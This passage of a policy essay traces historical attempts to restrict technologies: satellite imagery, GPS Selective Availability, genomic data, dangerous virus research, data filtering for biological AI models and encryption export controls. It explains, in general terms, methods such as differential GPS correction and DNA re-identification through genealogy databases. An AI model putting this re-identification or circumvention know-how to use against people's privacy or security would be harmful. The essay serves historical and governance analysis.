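The stated aim was to stop Iran from using the pictures to choose targets, but there is little sign that this worked. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used any American company's images. Iran had a Chinese-built satellite, TEE-01B, and used it to pick targets for its strikes in March and assess the damage afterwards, according to the French research institute Ifri (2026). The State Department later sanctioned Chinese companies, including The Earth Eye, which it said had supplied Iran with images during the war, according to Iran Watch's *Fact Sheet*.

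Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that foreign competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the places that American companies had stopped showing. Losing access to Planet's images may still have hurt Iran, since daily images would help anyone track equipment that moves. But a short delay in releasing the images would have removed most of that value. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay was enough to solve the targeting problem. Lair guessed that officials wanted the indefinite ban because the early pictures had embarrassed them.

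Journalists looked for substitutes too. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Airbus, the European aerospace company, kept supplying American news media with pictures of damage in Iran, and that Washington has no say over what foreign companies release. A single Airbus image costs a few hundred dollars. Images from the European Union's Copernicus programme are free, but its Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of only 10 metres.

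Those coarse pictures were useful for checking sharper ones. Iranian media had published 128 detailed satellite images of damage to American bases, which needed independent verification. *The Washington Post* compared 109 of them with Sentinel-2 images, looking for changes in the same places. It counted at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American sites, far more than the government had acknowledged.

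The blackout therefore made it more expensive for reporters to investigate places they already knew about. It did more harm to the search for unreported events, which requires frequent pictures of everywhere, because only Planet sold them. Logan Williams of the investigative group Bellingcat told CJR that Planet's coverage had helped the team find new stories and follow ships that hide their positions. Some of that evidence became available again when Planet reopened its archive after four months, too late for investigators trying to check a government's account in the first days after a strike.

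Overall, the American request delayed the public's access to images, made some of them more expensive and denied Iran very little. Withholding images comes closest to real denial when one supplier has no equal, as was true of Space Imaging in 2001 and of Planet's daily coverage in 2026.

Washington also asked the European Union on 26 May to hold back Sentinel images of part of the Gulf of Oman for 24 hours. A day's delay could protect a moving ship but would not hide a ruined building. The EU's governments agreed on 13 July, in the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026). Sixteen days later, the Council's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) declared the publication of this decision null and void without giving a reason, so it is unclear whether the delay was ever in force. Even so, an allied foreign supplier can be open to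 persuasion in a way that a Chinese company probably isn't.

Using this influence also encourages customers to leave. European companies took on business that American companies had given up, according to SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap*. The suspension of Ukraine's access had already made other governments more interested in owning satellites. Kelevitch doubts that ownership will make the Gulf states independent, since they will still need Finnish designs or Chinese rockets, but Washington can't switch those satellites off. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Such a plan could give Washington more control over Planet and Vantor, but foreign competitors could still sell images of the same places.

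## GPS: users corrected a degraded signal

The United States lost control over satellite images because other countries launched their own satellites. It had more control over the Global Positioning System (GPS), since the US Air Force ran all the GPS satellites. Civilians still got around the Pentagon's limit on GPS by using the Pentagon's own signal.

From March 1990 until May 2000, the US military deliberately added an error to the GPS signal, a policy called Selective Availability. Anyone with a receiver could find their approximate position, but only the US military and users it approved could get a precise one. The Pentagon wanted to stop enemies from guiding weapons with American satellites.

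### How a receiver finds its position

Each GPS satellite broadcasts a coded radio signal, along with the time and the details of its orbit. The receiver generates a copy of the code and shifts it in time until it lines up with the incoming one. The shift gives the signal's travel time, which the receiver multiplies by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite.

Three such distances would determine a position if the receiver had a perfect clock. Ordinary receivers don't have one, and a clock error of a millionth of a second makes every distance wrong by 300 metres. Because the error is the same for every satellite, a fourth satellite lets the receiver solve for it.

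The method also relies on the satellite's clock and stated orbit being accurate, and Selective Availability falsified both. One part, called dither, continually shifted the satellite's clock slightly. The other, called epsilon, added errors to the orbit data, so receivers calculated their positions using the wrong satellite location. Military receivers held cryptographic keys that let them remove both errors.

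The Pentagon hadn't originally expected to need to degrade the civilian signal. The satellites sent a coarse code for civilians and a precise one for the military, and the designers thought the coarse code would be accurate to only about 100 metres. In tests it was accurate to 20 to 30 metres, according to *The Global Positioning System*, a RAND study for the White House (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995). The Pentagon first planned to degrade civilian accuracy to 500 metres, but in 1983 it settled on 100.

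The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a separate report with the same main title, gives the typical errors in measuring the distance to one satellite, in metres:

| Source of error | Civilian, with Selective Availability | Civilian, without it | Military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Availability | 24.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper atmosphere (ionosphere) | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.01 |
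| Lower atmosphere | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary clock and orbit errors | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Receiver noise | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Reflected signals | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Combined error | 25.3 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| Horizontal accuracy | 101.2 | 32.5 | 16.4 |

The errors are independent and partly cancel, so the combined figure is the square root of the sum of their squares. The council doubled it to allow for the satellites' positions in the sky, then doubled it again to get a circle containing about 95 percent of the results. A civilian was usually within about 101 metres of the true position and a military user within about 16. Military receivers also used two frequencies, which let them measure the delay in the ionosphere and remove it.

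### How a nearby station undid the error

Civilians didn't have the keys needed to calculate the deliberate error, but they could measure it by placing a receiver at a spot surveyors had already located, a method called differential correction.

Suppose a satellite's signal carries a timestamp that is 80 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) too early. Light travels about 24 metres in that time, so the satellite seems 24 metres too far away. The ionosphere also delays the signal, which adds another 7 metres to the apparent distance. This example assumes, for simplicity, that the receivers' clocks are right.

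1. A reference station's computer uses the station's surveyed position and the satellite's broadcast orbit to calculate that the satellite should be 21,000,000 metres away.
2. The station's receiver measures 21,000,031 metres.
3. The station broadcasts a correction by radio: subtract 31 metres from the distance to this satellite.
4. A boat 30 kilometres away measures 21,012,033 metres to the same satellite. Its receiver subtracts 31 and gets 21,012,002.

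The true distance from the boat is 21,012,000 metres. The remaining 2 metres of error come from noise and reflections at the boat's receiver, which the station can't measure. The boat's receiver corrects its distances to the other satellites in the same way and then calculates its position as usual. The correction also cancels out false orbit data, provided the satellite is in nearly the same direction from the boat and the station.

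The station's operators don't need to know what caused the 31 metres, so the correction removes natural errors along with the deliberate one. This let civilians get more accurate positions than the signal the Pentagon was protecting could provide. If only the noise and reflections in the table remain, the combined error is 1.9 metres and the horizontal accuracy is about 8 metres. Noise at the station might raise the accuracy figure to 11 metres. Pace and colleagues give a range of 3 to 14 metres from published tests, compared with 16 metres for the military service.

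Dither made the work harder because a correction soon went out of date. The National Research Council took a typical acceleration in the error of 0.004 metres per second squared and asked how long the error would take to drift by 0.2 metres. Since drift is half the acceleration times the time squared, the answer is 10 seconds. Without dither, a correction would have lasted about 22 minutes.

Distance also limited simple corrections, which worked best within 100 or 200 kilometres of the station because satellite signals reached more distant receivers at a different angle and through different air. Networks of stations could cover a continent by sending measurements to a central computer, which calculated corrections for the whole area and broadcast them by satellite.

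None of this surprised the Pentagon. *The Application of NAVSTAR Differential GPS to Civil Helicopter Operations* (Beser and Parkinson, 1981), a report for NASA, proposed that civilians use differential correction to counter Selective Availability nearly nine years before the Pentagon switched the error on.

### Who wanted it gone

The military was one of the first users to need relief from the degraded signal. According to *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026), the army had only 550 of its own portable GPS sets for combat troops in the 1991 Gulf War. Soldiers instead taped civilian receivers to their vehicles, including some their parents had mailed to them.

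Porteous and Kaplan write that these soldiers had to put up with degraded positions. The National Research Council, reporting only four years after the war, says the Pentagon removed the deliberate error for the duration because it had too few military receivers, and did the same for the same reason in the first phase of the occupation of Haiti. The council's version is probably right. It also reflects worse on the policy, because it means the Pentagon suspended a control it had built for wartime, and since the error was worldwide, any Iraqi with a receiver got the better signal too.

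Industry wanted accuracy too. The National Research Council cited a consultant's forecast, *Report From Mr. Michael Dyment, Booz Allen & Hamilton* (Dyment, 1995), that sales in the North American market over the ten years from 1994 would total $42 billion if the restriction stayed and $64 billion if it was lifted. Pace and colleagues were less sure that the restriction mattered so much, because they thought falling prices drove sales far more than accuracy did.

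Meanwhile, civilian agencies were paying to correct the signal. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) awarded a $475 million contract for the Wide Area Augmentation System, a national network of reference stations that would send corrections to aircraft by satellite. Porteous and Kaplan describe this as one department spending money to reverse errors that another was inserting. That is partly fair, because Selective Availability made the system more complex and expensive, though the National Research Council didn't say by how much. But the council found that the FAA would have needed such a system anyway, because basic GPS was not available reliably enough and could not adequately warn pilots of faulty signals.

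The restriction also made foreign governments doubt America's commitment to GPS as a service for the world, according to a study ordered by Congress that Ramon Lopez of FlightGlobal reported on in 1995. Russia was completing an alternative, GLONASS, which had no deliberate error and was about as accurate as undegraded GPS.

### Jamming one region instead

By 1995 the argument was about whether the restriction still hindered an enemy. Pentagon officials thought it did, because they expected enemies to use the uncorrected civilian signal rather than differential correction, which took more skill. They also said American forces could jam or destroy any correction stations.

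The National Research Council replied that anyone able to build a GPS-guided weapon could manage differential correction too. A correction station took less than an hour to install and could broadcast in short, faint bursts that were hard to detect. Commercial services already offered accuracy close to 1 metre in most populated parts of the world. An accuracy of 100 metres was enough for an attack meant to terrorise a city.

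The council recommended jamming, which means broadcasting radio noise so that receivers can't detect the satellites' signals. Jamming affects only the region where the fighting is. It also defeats differential correction, because a receiver that can't detect the signals has no distances to correct.

Jamming the civilian signal had a serious drawback for American forces, because some of their own receivers would then have trouble starting. Most military sets locked onto the civilian code first to find their place in the military code, which has about 6 trillion possible alignments. The civilian code repeats every millisecond and has only about a thousand, so a receiver can try them all in a fraction of a second. The council thought that the technology for a better receiver already existed and that troops could learn to operate under jamming in less than three years.

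The two 1995 studies disagreed about what to do in the meantime. The council wanted to set the error to zero immediately but let the government restore it during the next three years. Pace and colleagues wanted to keep the error until the military had shown it could block GPS and the correction services.

President Clinton's policy of March 1996 was closer to the second view. According to the text published by SpaceNews, the United States intended to end Selective Availability "within a decade" and give the armed forces time to prepare. They needed only four years, and on 1 May 2000 Clinton ended the restriction, effective at midnight. Arthur Money, a senior Pentagon official, said the department had demonstrated that it could deny GPS in a threatened area.

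President Clinton promised civilians up to ten times the accuracy in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000). This was a larger improvement than the table suggests, but the table's figures are cautious, and measurements without the deliberate error had already come within 5 to 10 metres. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature that degraded the signal, according to the *Selective Availability* page on its GPS website.

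The civilian and military GPS codes shared a frequency, so a strong jammer could drown out both. The Pentagon therefore developed a new military signal, M-code, whose power lies on either side of that frequency. Porteous and Kaplan report that the ground control system built to manage M-code had cost $6.3 billion by the time the Space Force cancelled it in April 2026.

### Why the encrypted code lasted longer

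The Pentagon protected its precise code with encryption instead, which it kept on almost continuously from 31 January 1994. A receiver without the key couldn't generate a matching copy of the code. A reference station could compare a degraded distance with the true one, but it couldn't get a normal distance measurement from the encrypted code.

Scientists partly got around the encryption by taking some measurements from the two military frequencies without decoding them, but the National Research Council found that encryption limited the performance of such methods and raised costs. Porteous and Kaplan conclude that encryption, which withheld access, was much harder to undo than the degradation of the signal.

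Encryption kept civilians out of the military code, but it did not keep accuracy scarce, which was what the Pentagon had wanted. By the mid-1990s a civilian with a differential receiver could match or beat the accuracy of the encrypted service without decrypting anything. Encryption still made it hard for an enemy to fool military receivers with fake signals, and it gave American forces a signal of their own to use while they jammed the civilian one. The National Research Council therefore advised the Pentagon to keep encryption even as it dropped Selective Availability.

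The government wanted civilians to use GPS, so the Pentagon couldn't encrypt everything. Beser and Parkinson noted that navigation, unlike secret communications, could be degraded gradually. The Pentagon could therefore offer the public a poorer service, but users could correct any signal that was good enough to be useful.

### Did the restriction buy useful time?

Porteous and Kaplan use the case to argue for more targeted limits on AI. They describe Selective Availability as an interim measure rather than a failure, saying it addressed a real danger while the military developed jamming and better signals.

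The best support for this comes from cruise missiles, which Pace and colleagues considered the most significant future threat from hostile use of GPS. A missile flying 100 metres above the ground can receive an ordinary line-of-sight correction broadcast only within about 40 kilometres of the ground station. Lower radio frequencies reach further, but an enemy would still have had to arrange corrections along the route. In the early 1990s, when there were fewer correction services, the restriction may well have made such a weapon harder to build.

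It made much less difference to ballistic missiles. Pace and colleagues calculated that GPS could improve the overall accuracy of missiles such as the Scud by 20 to 25 percent, and that the degraded signal could provide most of that benefit. The restriction may even have encouraged the spread of differential services by giving customers a reason to pay for them.

So Porteous and Kaplan's reading is plausible for the first few years but weak for the last five. By 1995 an enemy could buy corrections or set up a station. By 2000 the government had concluded in its threat assessments that ending the restriction would hardly affect national security, according to a textbook on O'Reilly's website.

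The Pentagon also seems to have been slow to use the time. Five years after it switched on the error, its other defences against hostile use of GPS were still inadequate, in the National Research Council's judgement. The Pentagon announced a working replacement only after President Clinton had committed the government to switching off the error. His deadline may have contributed as much to that replacement as the extra years did.

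## Genomic data: sharing was the rule before control was tried

Geneticists tried to prevent a data bottleneck from the start, whereas the Pentagon planned to limit GPS accuracy before most civilians had a receiver. In 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA, met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories should post new stretches of human sequence online, daily if possible. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the agreement, one aim was to stop the largest centres from gaining a privileged position over the information.

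A DNA sequence is a string of letters that anyone can copy from a public website. Officials later began to worry that such data could be used to identify a person from a DNA sample, or to recreate or alter a dangerous virus. Governments tried to control both uses, which otherwise have little in common, after much of the data was already public.

### The closure of 2008

Most DNA is the same in everyone. Medical researchers look mainly at SNPs (single nucleotide polymorphisms), places where people commonly differ by one letter. A typical study compares patients with healthy people and publishes, for each SNP, how common each letter is in the two groups. Scientists assumed that no one could identify individuals from these pooled figures, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) let anyone download them.

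*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that the assumption was wrong. Suppose half the letters at some SNP in the general population are A, and a man has inherited an A from both parents. If he is one of 1,000 people in a study, he raises the study's expected share of A by 0.05 percentage points. Chance alone moves the share in a group that size by about 1.1 points, so a single SNP can't show whether he is in the study. Over 10,000 SNPs of this kind, the chance differences mostly cancel out but his small effects don't, and the average shift is about 4.5 times the remaining noise.

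The team tested the method on mixtures of real DNA and detected people who had contributed less than 0.1 percent of the total. On 25 August 2008, four days before the paper was published, NIH took the pooled results of individual studies off its public databases and made researchers apply for them. The Wellcome Trust's consortium in Britain and the Broad Institute in Massachusetts withdrew theirs too.

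The danger was fairly narrow. NIH (2008) explained in a fact sheet that an intruder would already need a person's detailed DNA profile, and would learn only that the person had been in a certain group, such as the patients in a study of one disease.

The closure lasted ten years. Participants in a workshop described by NHGRI, NIH's genome institute, called the restrictions a major obstacle to combining results from tens of thousands of genomes. Meanwhile, journals kept printing pooled results, and other researchers built public collections of them. On 1 November 2018, NIH reopened most of the data but kept limits on studies with particular privacy concerns, such as those of isolated communities (NIH 2018).

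NIH's *Access to Genomic Summary Results* says officials knew of no case in which anyone had used pooled results to identify a participant, apart from research meant to show it was possible. The closure may have prevented some cases, but similar data had been available elsewhere the whole time, so it seems more likely that hardly anyone wanted to try.

### Finding a person through relatives

By the time NIH reopened its files, police had found a much more useful way to put a name to anonymous DNA.

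CODIS, the American police DNA database, held profiles of more than 13 million people in 2018, most of them convicted of a crime. Most profiles record only 13 places in the genome, which is enough to recognise the same person again and sometimes a close relative, but not to distinguish a distant cousin from a stranger.

Consumer ancestry tests read hundreds of thousands of SNPs, enough to identify distant cousins. People inherit DNA in long blocks, and two relatives who inherit the same block from a shared ancestor have matching letters throughout it. Third cousins share a pair of great-great-grandparents, and each cousin inherits on average one-sixteenth of their DNA from each member of that pair. The cousins therefore share about 2 × (1/16)², or 0.78 percent, of their DNA. Edge and Coop (2018), in *How lucky was the genetic investigation in the Golden State Killer case*, explain that software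 can usually detect this small amount because it comes in a few long pieces. About 2 percent of third cousins share no such pieces.

A search goes like this:

1. A laboratory reads the SNPs in the unknown person's sample and puts them in the file format of a consumer test.
2. The investigator uploads the file to a genealogy database, which returns a list of relatives and how much DNA each one shares.
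3. Genealogists use public records to trace the relatives back to a common ancestor.
4. They then trace that ancestor's descendants forward to the present, looking for someone of the right age and sex who lived in the right place.

After CODIS produced no match, Californian investigators used this method to look for the Golden State Killer, who committed at least 12 murders and 45 rapes between 1976 and 1986. They opened an ordinary user account on GEDmatch, a website where about 950,000 people had uploaded their test results to look for relatives. There they found 10 to 20 probable third to fourth cousins of the killer, most of whom he had probably never met. Police arrested Joseph DeAngelo, a former police officer, on 24 April 2018, as *Should police have access to genetic genealogy databases?* recounts. DeAngelo later pleaded guilty to 13 murders, according to the Center for Genetics and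 Society.

### Why a small database is enough

GEDmatch's users were a tiny share of the American population, but the search worked because people have so many distant relatives. Someone with a handful of first cousins may have dozens or hundreds of third cousins, any of whom can provide a lead.

If a share *s* of the population has joined a database, the chance that it includes at least one of a person's *n* relatives is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to a person with 8 first cousins and 200 third cousins. The formula assumes that relatives join independently, which isn't quite true because they may share an interest in family history.

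| Share of population in database | Chance that you are in it | At least one of 8 first cousins | At least one of 200 third cousins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 87% |
| 2% | 2% | 15% | 98% |

The last row is consistent with an estimate cited in *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets*, a review of such methods, that a database covering 2 percent of a population would give nearly everyone in that population a third-cousin match. Searching for more distant relatives eventually stops helping because, although people have even more fifth and sixth cousins, a growing proportion of those cousins share no detectable DNA with them.

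Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018), in *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, searched the data of 1.28 million people who had taken consumer tests and counted how often a third cousin or closer relative turned up. They projected that this would happen in about 60 percent of searches for people of European descent. They also ran 30 searches on GEDmatch, of which 76 percent succeeded, as Live Science reported. With so few searches, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the true rate there may not have been much higher than 60 percent. People of Northern European ancestry, who made up about three-quarters of the main database, were the easiest to match.

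Yeager reported in *Technique to Track Golden State Killer Suspect Could Find You Too* that, starting from a cousin's name, the team could cut the candidates from over a million to roughly 20 by adding a basic fact such as the person's age. To show that this could identify a real person, the researchers took the anonymous genome of a woman in the 1000 Genomes Project, a public research collection, and uploaded it to GEDmatch. It matched two distant cousins, one in North Dakota and one in Wyoming. The researchers found the couple both cousins descended from, traced hundreds of the couple's other descendants, and identified the woman within a day.

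Science News' *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans* reported that, based on these results, a database of about 3 million people would make virtually any American of European descent identifiable. It also quoted people who do this work for the police and thought the demonstration made identification look too easy. Ellen Greytak of the company Parabon NanoLabs called the gap between a match and an identification "absolutely massive". Her colleague CeCe Moore, a genealogist, pointed out that the woman's cousins had already worked out part of the family tree. Adoptions, aliases and unknown fathers often spoil real cases.

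The 60 percent figure is the share of people with a findable relative, and fewer could be named with reasonable effort. Still, *Investigative genetic genealogy practices warranting policy attention* reports that American police have used the method to identify hundreds of perpetrators and unknown dead since 2018.

The companies now set the main limit on police searches. The four largest consumer databases had more than 41 million customers in July 2022, according to *Bridging Disciplines to Form a New One*, and nearly 34 million of them were with AncestryDNA and 23andMe, which don't permit these searches. Only GEDmatch and FamilyTreeDNA, which are much smaller, permit them, and both let customers choose whether to take part. GEDmatch has about 2 million profiles, according to *Past, Present and Future Perspectives of Forensic Genetics*.

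As with Google's decision not to release face search, the companies with the most data hold back, but a smaller collection can already be used to trace much of one population. Customers' choice about police searches also depends on officers identifying themselves, which a user with an ordinary account doesn't have to do. A person who has never taken a test has no say, because their cousins have supplied the data.

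### The 2025 limits on foreign access

In April 2025 the United States began to restrict other countries' access to Americans' DNA. The programme, which the Justice Department's *Data Security* page describes as "what are effectively export controls", applies to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Americans may not sell or otherwise provide genomic data on more than 100 Americans to these countries, or to companies they control, in a commercial transaction. The ban also covers blood and tissue samples from which a buyer could extract such data.

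The threshold is much stricter than those for other personal data. A Justice Department fact sheet gives limits of 1,000 people for biometric data such as face images, 10,000 for health records and 100,000 for identifiers such as social security numbers. Removing names doesn't exempt a dataset, which makes sense after Erlich's demonstration. NIH also closed its controlled-access databases to institutions in the six countries from 4 April, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025).

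Earlier sharing left a large gap in the rule, which doesn't apply to data that is already lawfully public, such as material in open-access repositories. This exemption presumably covers the collection from which Erlich's team took the woman's genome. Because the rule governs transactions, it also can't retrieve copies that are already abroad.

It may do more for unreleased data, especially large collections that link DNA to medical records. Other officials are tightening access to the same kind of material. In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a new policy for all its controlled-access data. The UK Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published in July 2026, sets out guidance on who may use human genomic data.

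### Publishing research on dangerous viruses

Virologists deposited their sequences in public databases, where other laboratories could use them to develop tests and vaccines and to track how a virus was changing. According to *Integrating evolutionary aspects into dual-use discussion*, influenza researchers hardly considered malicious uses of their work until quite recently.

The 1918 influenza virus was an early test of open sharing. It killed up to 100 million people, including an unusual number of healthy young adults, and scientists wanted to know why. In October 2005 *Nature* published the last part of its genome and *Science* published an account of the virus's reconstruction. Shortly beforehand, American health officials had asked a new panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to look at the work. Its members supported publication because they thought understanding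 the virus would help people prepare for the next pandemic. The technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy objected in *The New York Times* that the genome amounted to a weapon design and should never have been made public.

The same board took the opposite position six years later. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams funded by the US government, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that could pass through the air between ferrets, the animals usually used in place of humans in flu research. Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta in September, and both teams submitted papers to journals.

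In December the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the information needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its members accepted that the papers might help with vaccines or with monitoring bird populations for dangerous mutations, but didn't think these benefits justified the risk. Only approved researchers would receive the full details, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

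The board had no legal authority over the journals, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out, and could only advise them. The plan also needed a system for approving recipients and sending them the details securely, and none existed. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication, partly for that reason. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its advice, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. The Dutch government, which did have some legal power, made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*, and then granted the licence.

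All this delayed the papers by some months. In January 2012, flu researchers also agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. I think the pause was more useful than the delay, because it affected what scientists did next and didn't depend on keeping a finished result secret.

### From guarded samples to materials and skill

Anyone who wanted a particular virus used to need a sample of it, from an infected animal or a laboratory freezer. Governments could therefore protect the public by guarding the samples. Smallpox is the clearest case, since the only known stocks are in two secure stores, one in Russia and one in the United States.

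In January 2018 a Canadian team published a paper describing how it had recreated horsepox without a sample of the virus. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that is not a significant disease in people. According to Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, the team worked from the genetic sequence of a virus isolated from a Mongolian horse in 1976, with modest funding from a company that hoped to sell a smallpox vaccine. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), Noyce and Evans, two of the scientists on the team, acknowledged that synthesis weakens any policy that relies on locking up stocks of a virus.

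This bypassed the guarded samples, much as foreign satellites bypassed controls on images. The samples are as scarce as before, but they are no longer the only possible source of the virus. A public sequence isn't enough to make a virus, though. Somebody still needs the physical materials and the skill to use them, and these are now the main barriers.

Experts disagreed about how much easier the horsepox paper had made it to recreate smallpox. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that it had made this technically easier and that the benefits didn't justify doing so. Koblentz also doubted the benefits, arguing that the case for a horsepox-based vaccine was scientifically and commercially weak. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, saw no major change in the likelihood that anyone would bring smallpox back. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment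 of the Risks and Benefits*, noted that much of the information was already in the literature. They wrote in a later erratum that the horsepox paper might give extra help only to "experienced actors".

That last point is persuasive because the people who recreated horsepox were experts, but it is less reassuring about a government or group that can hire experts.

Materials and skill are easier to control than a published sequence. A supplier can refuse an order, and many companies that make DNA already screen orders and customers. Skill takes years of practice and can't be downloaded the way a sequence can. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study of four earlier technologies, likewise found important differences between governing physical assets and governing information. It suggests that the rules for genetic engineering might suit AI that is widely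 accessible but very risky, and that those for nuclear technology might suit AI that needs large, visible resources.

### Leaving data out of AI models

Biological AI models could weaken the skill barrier by doing some of an expert's work. In response, their developers have tried to build a new bottleneck into the models by leaving certain data out of the training set, though that data remains public.

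The best-known example is Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world, whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, also removed a large set of viral proteins. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) describe both decisions and test the approach in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

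They trained protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins. Leaving out the viral data made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but had almost no effect on their performance with other proteins. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size. Between the smallest model and the largest, filtered models improved 99 percent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36 percent as much for viral proteins, an uncertain figure with a plausible range of 13 to 60 percent. A single family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, so filtering doesn't protect equally against everything it removes.

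Filtering can also work on text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that language models trained without text related to biological threats lacked knowledge of those threats. Removing toxic or generally harmful text has worked less well for other researchers, and some of their models became safer when they left it in. *Deep Ignorance* offers a plausible explanation: a model can't easily know specialised facts it has never seen, but it may need examples of bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

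Excluding data from training generally works for longer than adding safeguards afterward, but Maiwald and colleagues concluded that it is not a durable protection for protein models with public weights.

### Controlling the data before it reaches a model

The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open chose to filter their data. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that governments require such filtering, with safety agencies setting the criteria and auditors checking the results. They also propose that owners of dangerous documents insert canary tokens, unique strings that developers' software can detect and use to skip the text. Neither measure does much against a developer who wants the dangerous capability. Such a developer could ignore the tokens or even use them to find the documents.

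For that reason the proposal also includes tiered access to the data itself. Most data would stay open, but companies that sell datasets would have to verify their customers' identities, and anyone who wanted a particularly dangerous dataset might need a licence or a background check. The advisory board wanted much the same for the H5N1 papers in 2011 but had no way to carry it out. NIH's controlled-access databases show that an institution can run such a system for years if it sets one up in advance.

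Developers could also apply tiers to the models. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. Vaccine researchers and other trusted users could then have the complete version, whereas filtering leaves them with the same weakened model as everyone else.

Tiered access is most likely to work for data that nobody has published yet, such as new laboratory measurements of how mutations change a virus. It can do little about the sequences that scientists have been posting for decades. Hausenloy and colleagues also warn that an unregulated model could generate dangerous training data for other models, in which case a developer might not need the restricted dataset.

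## Encryption: the methods were published and copied

Like a DNA sequence, an encryption method is information that anyone can copy once it is public. American intelligence agencies relied on reading other countries' messages, so in the 1970s the US government tried to control encryption research. That attempt failed, but export controls kept strong encryption out of most ordinary software for another two decades.

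### Why each bit matters

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a secret number that a computer stores as a string of 0s and 1s, called bits. If the method has no flaws, an eavesdropper who knows the method but not the key can read the message only by trying one key after another.

A one-bit key has two possible values. Each added bit doubles that number, because it can be 0 or 1 with each existing value, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer than a 40-bit key, so trying every value takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long.

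The table gives the time two real machines would have needed to try every key. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used the first, an $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. The second, a special-purpose machine from 1998, tested about 90 billion a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Computer of 1996 | Special-purpose machine of 1998 |
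|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 700,000 years | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

On average, a search finds the right key halfway through. The figures assume that a machine tests keys for every cipher at the same speed. That isn't quite true, but the differences are tiny compared with the gaps between the rows. At 128 bits, even the faster machine would need billions of times the age of the universe. The extra bits add almost no computation for the owner of the message.

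### How the monopoly on knowledge ended

After the Second World War, cryptography was almost entirely a military technology. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, trace the end of that monopoly to two developments in the 1970s. Diffie co-invented the second, and both authors worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems, so they were not neutral about export rules.

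The first development was the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM had completed a cipher with a 128-bit key in 1971. The government later asked for a cipher to protect its unclassified data. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, IBM offered a version with a 56-bit key. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reports that critics suspected the NSA wanted a cipher it could still break, since companies would sell it worldwide. In 1977 Diffie and his colleague Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try every DES key in about a day. The government adopted DES that year and published the full method, so any competent programmer could write a version of it.

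The second was public-key cryptography. With older methods, somebody had to deliver a shared secret key before two people could exchange secret messages. In a public-key system, each person publishes one key and keeps a related key private, which lets strangers exchange secrets over an open line. Internet shopping depends on this. In the best-known system, RSA, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can work out those primes can also work out the private key.

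The government wanted the kind of power over cryptography that the Department of Energy claimed over atomic research, where information could be secret from the moment somebody thought of it. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication. The committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for an opinion. The agency could then advise against publication but not prevent it, much as the biosecurity board later could with the bird flu papers.

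### Why export control worked for longer

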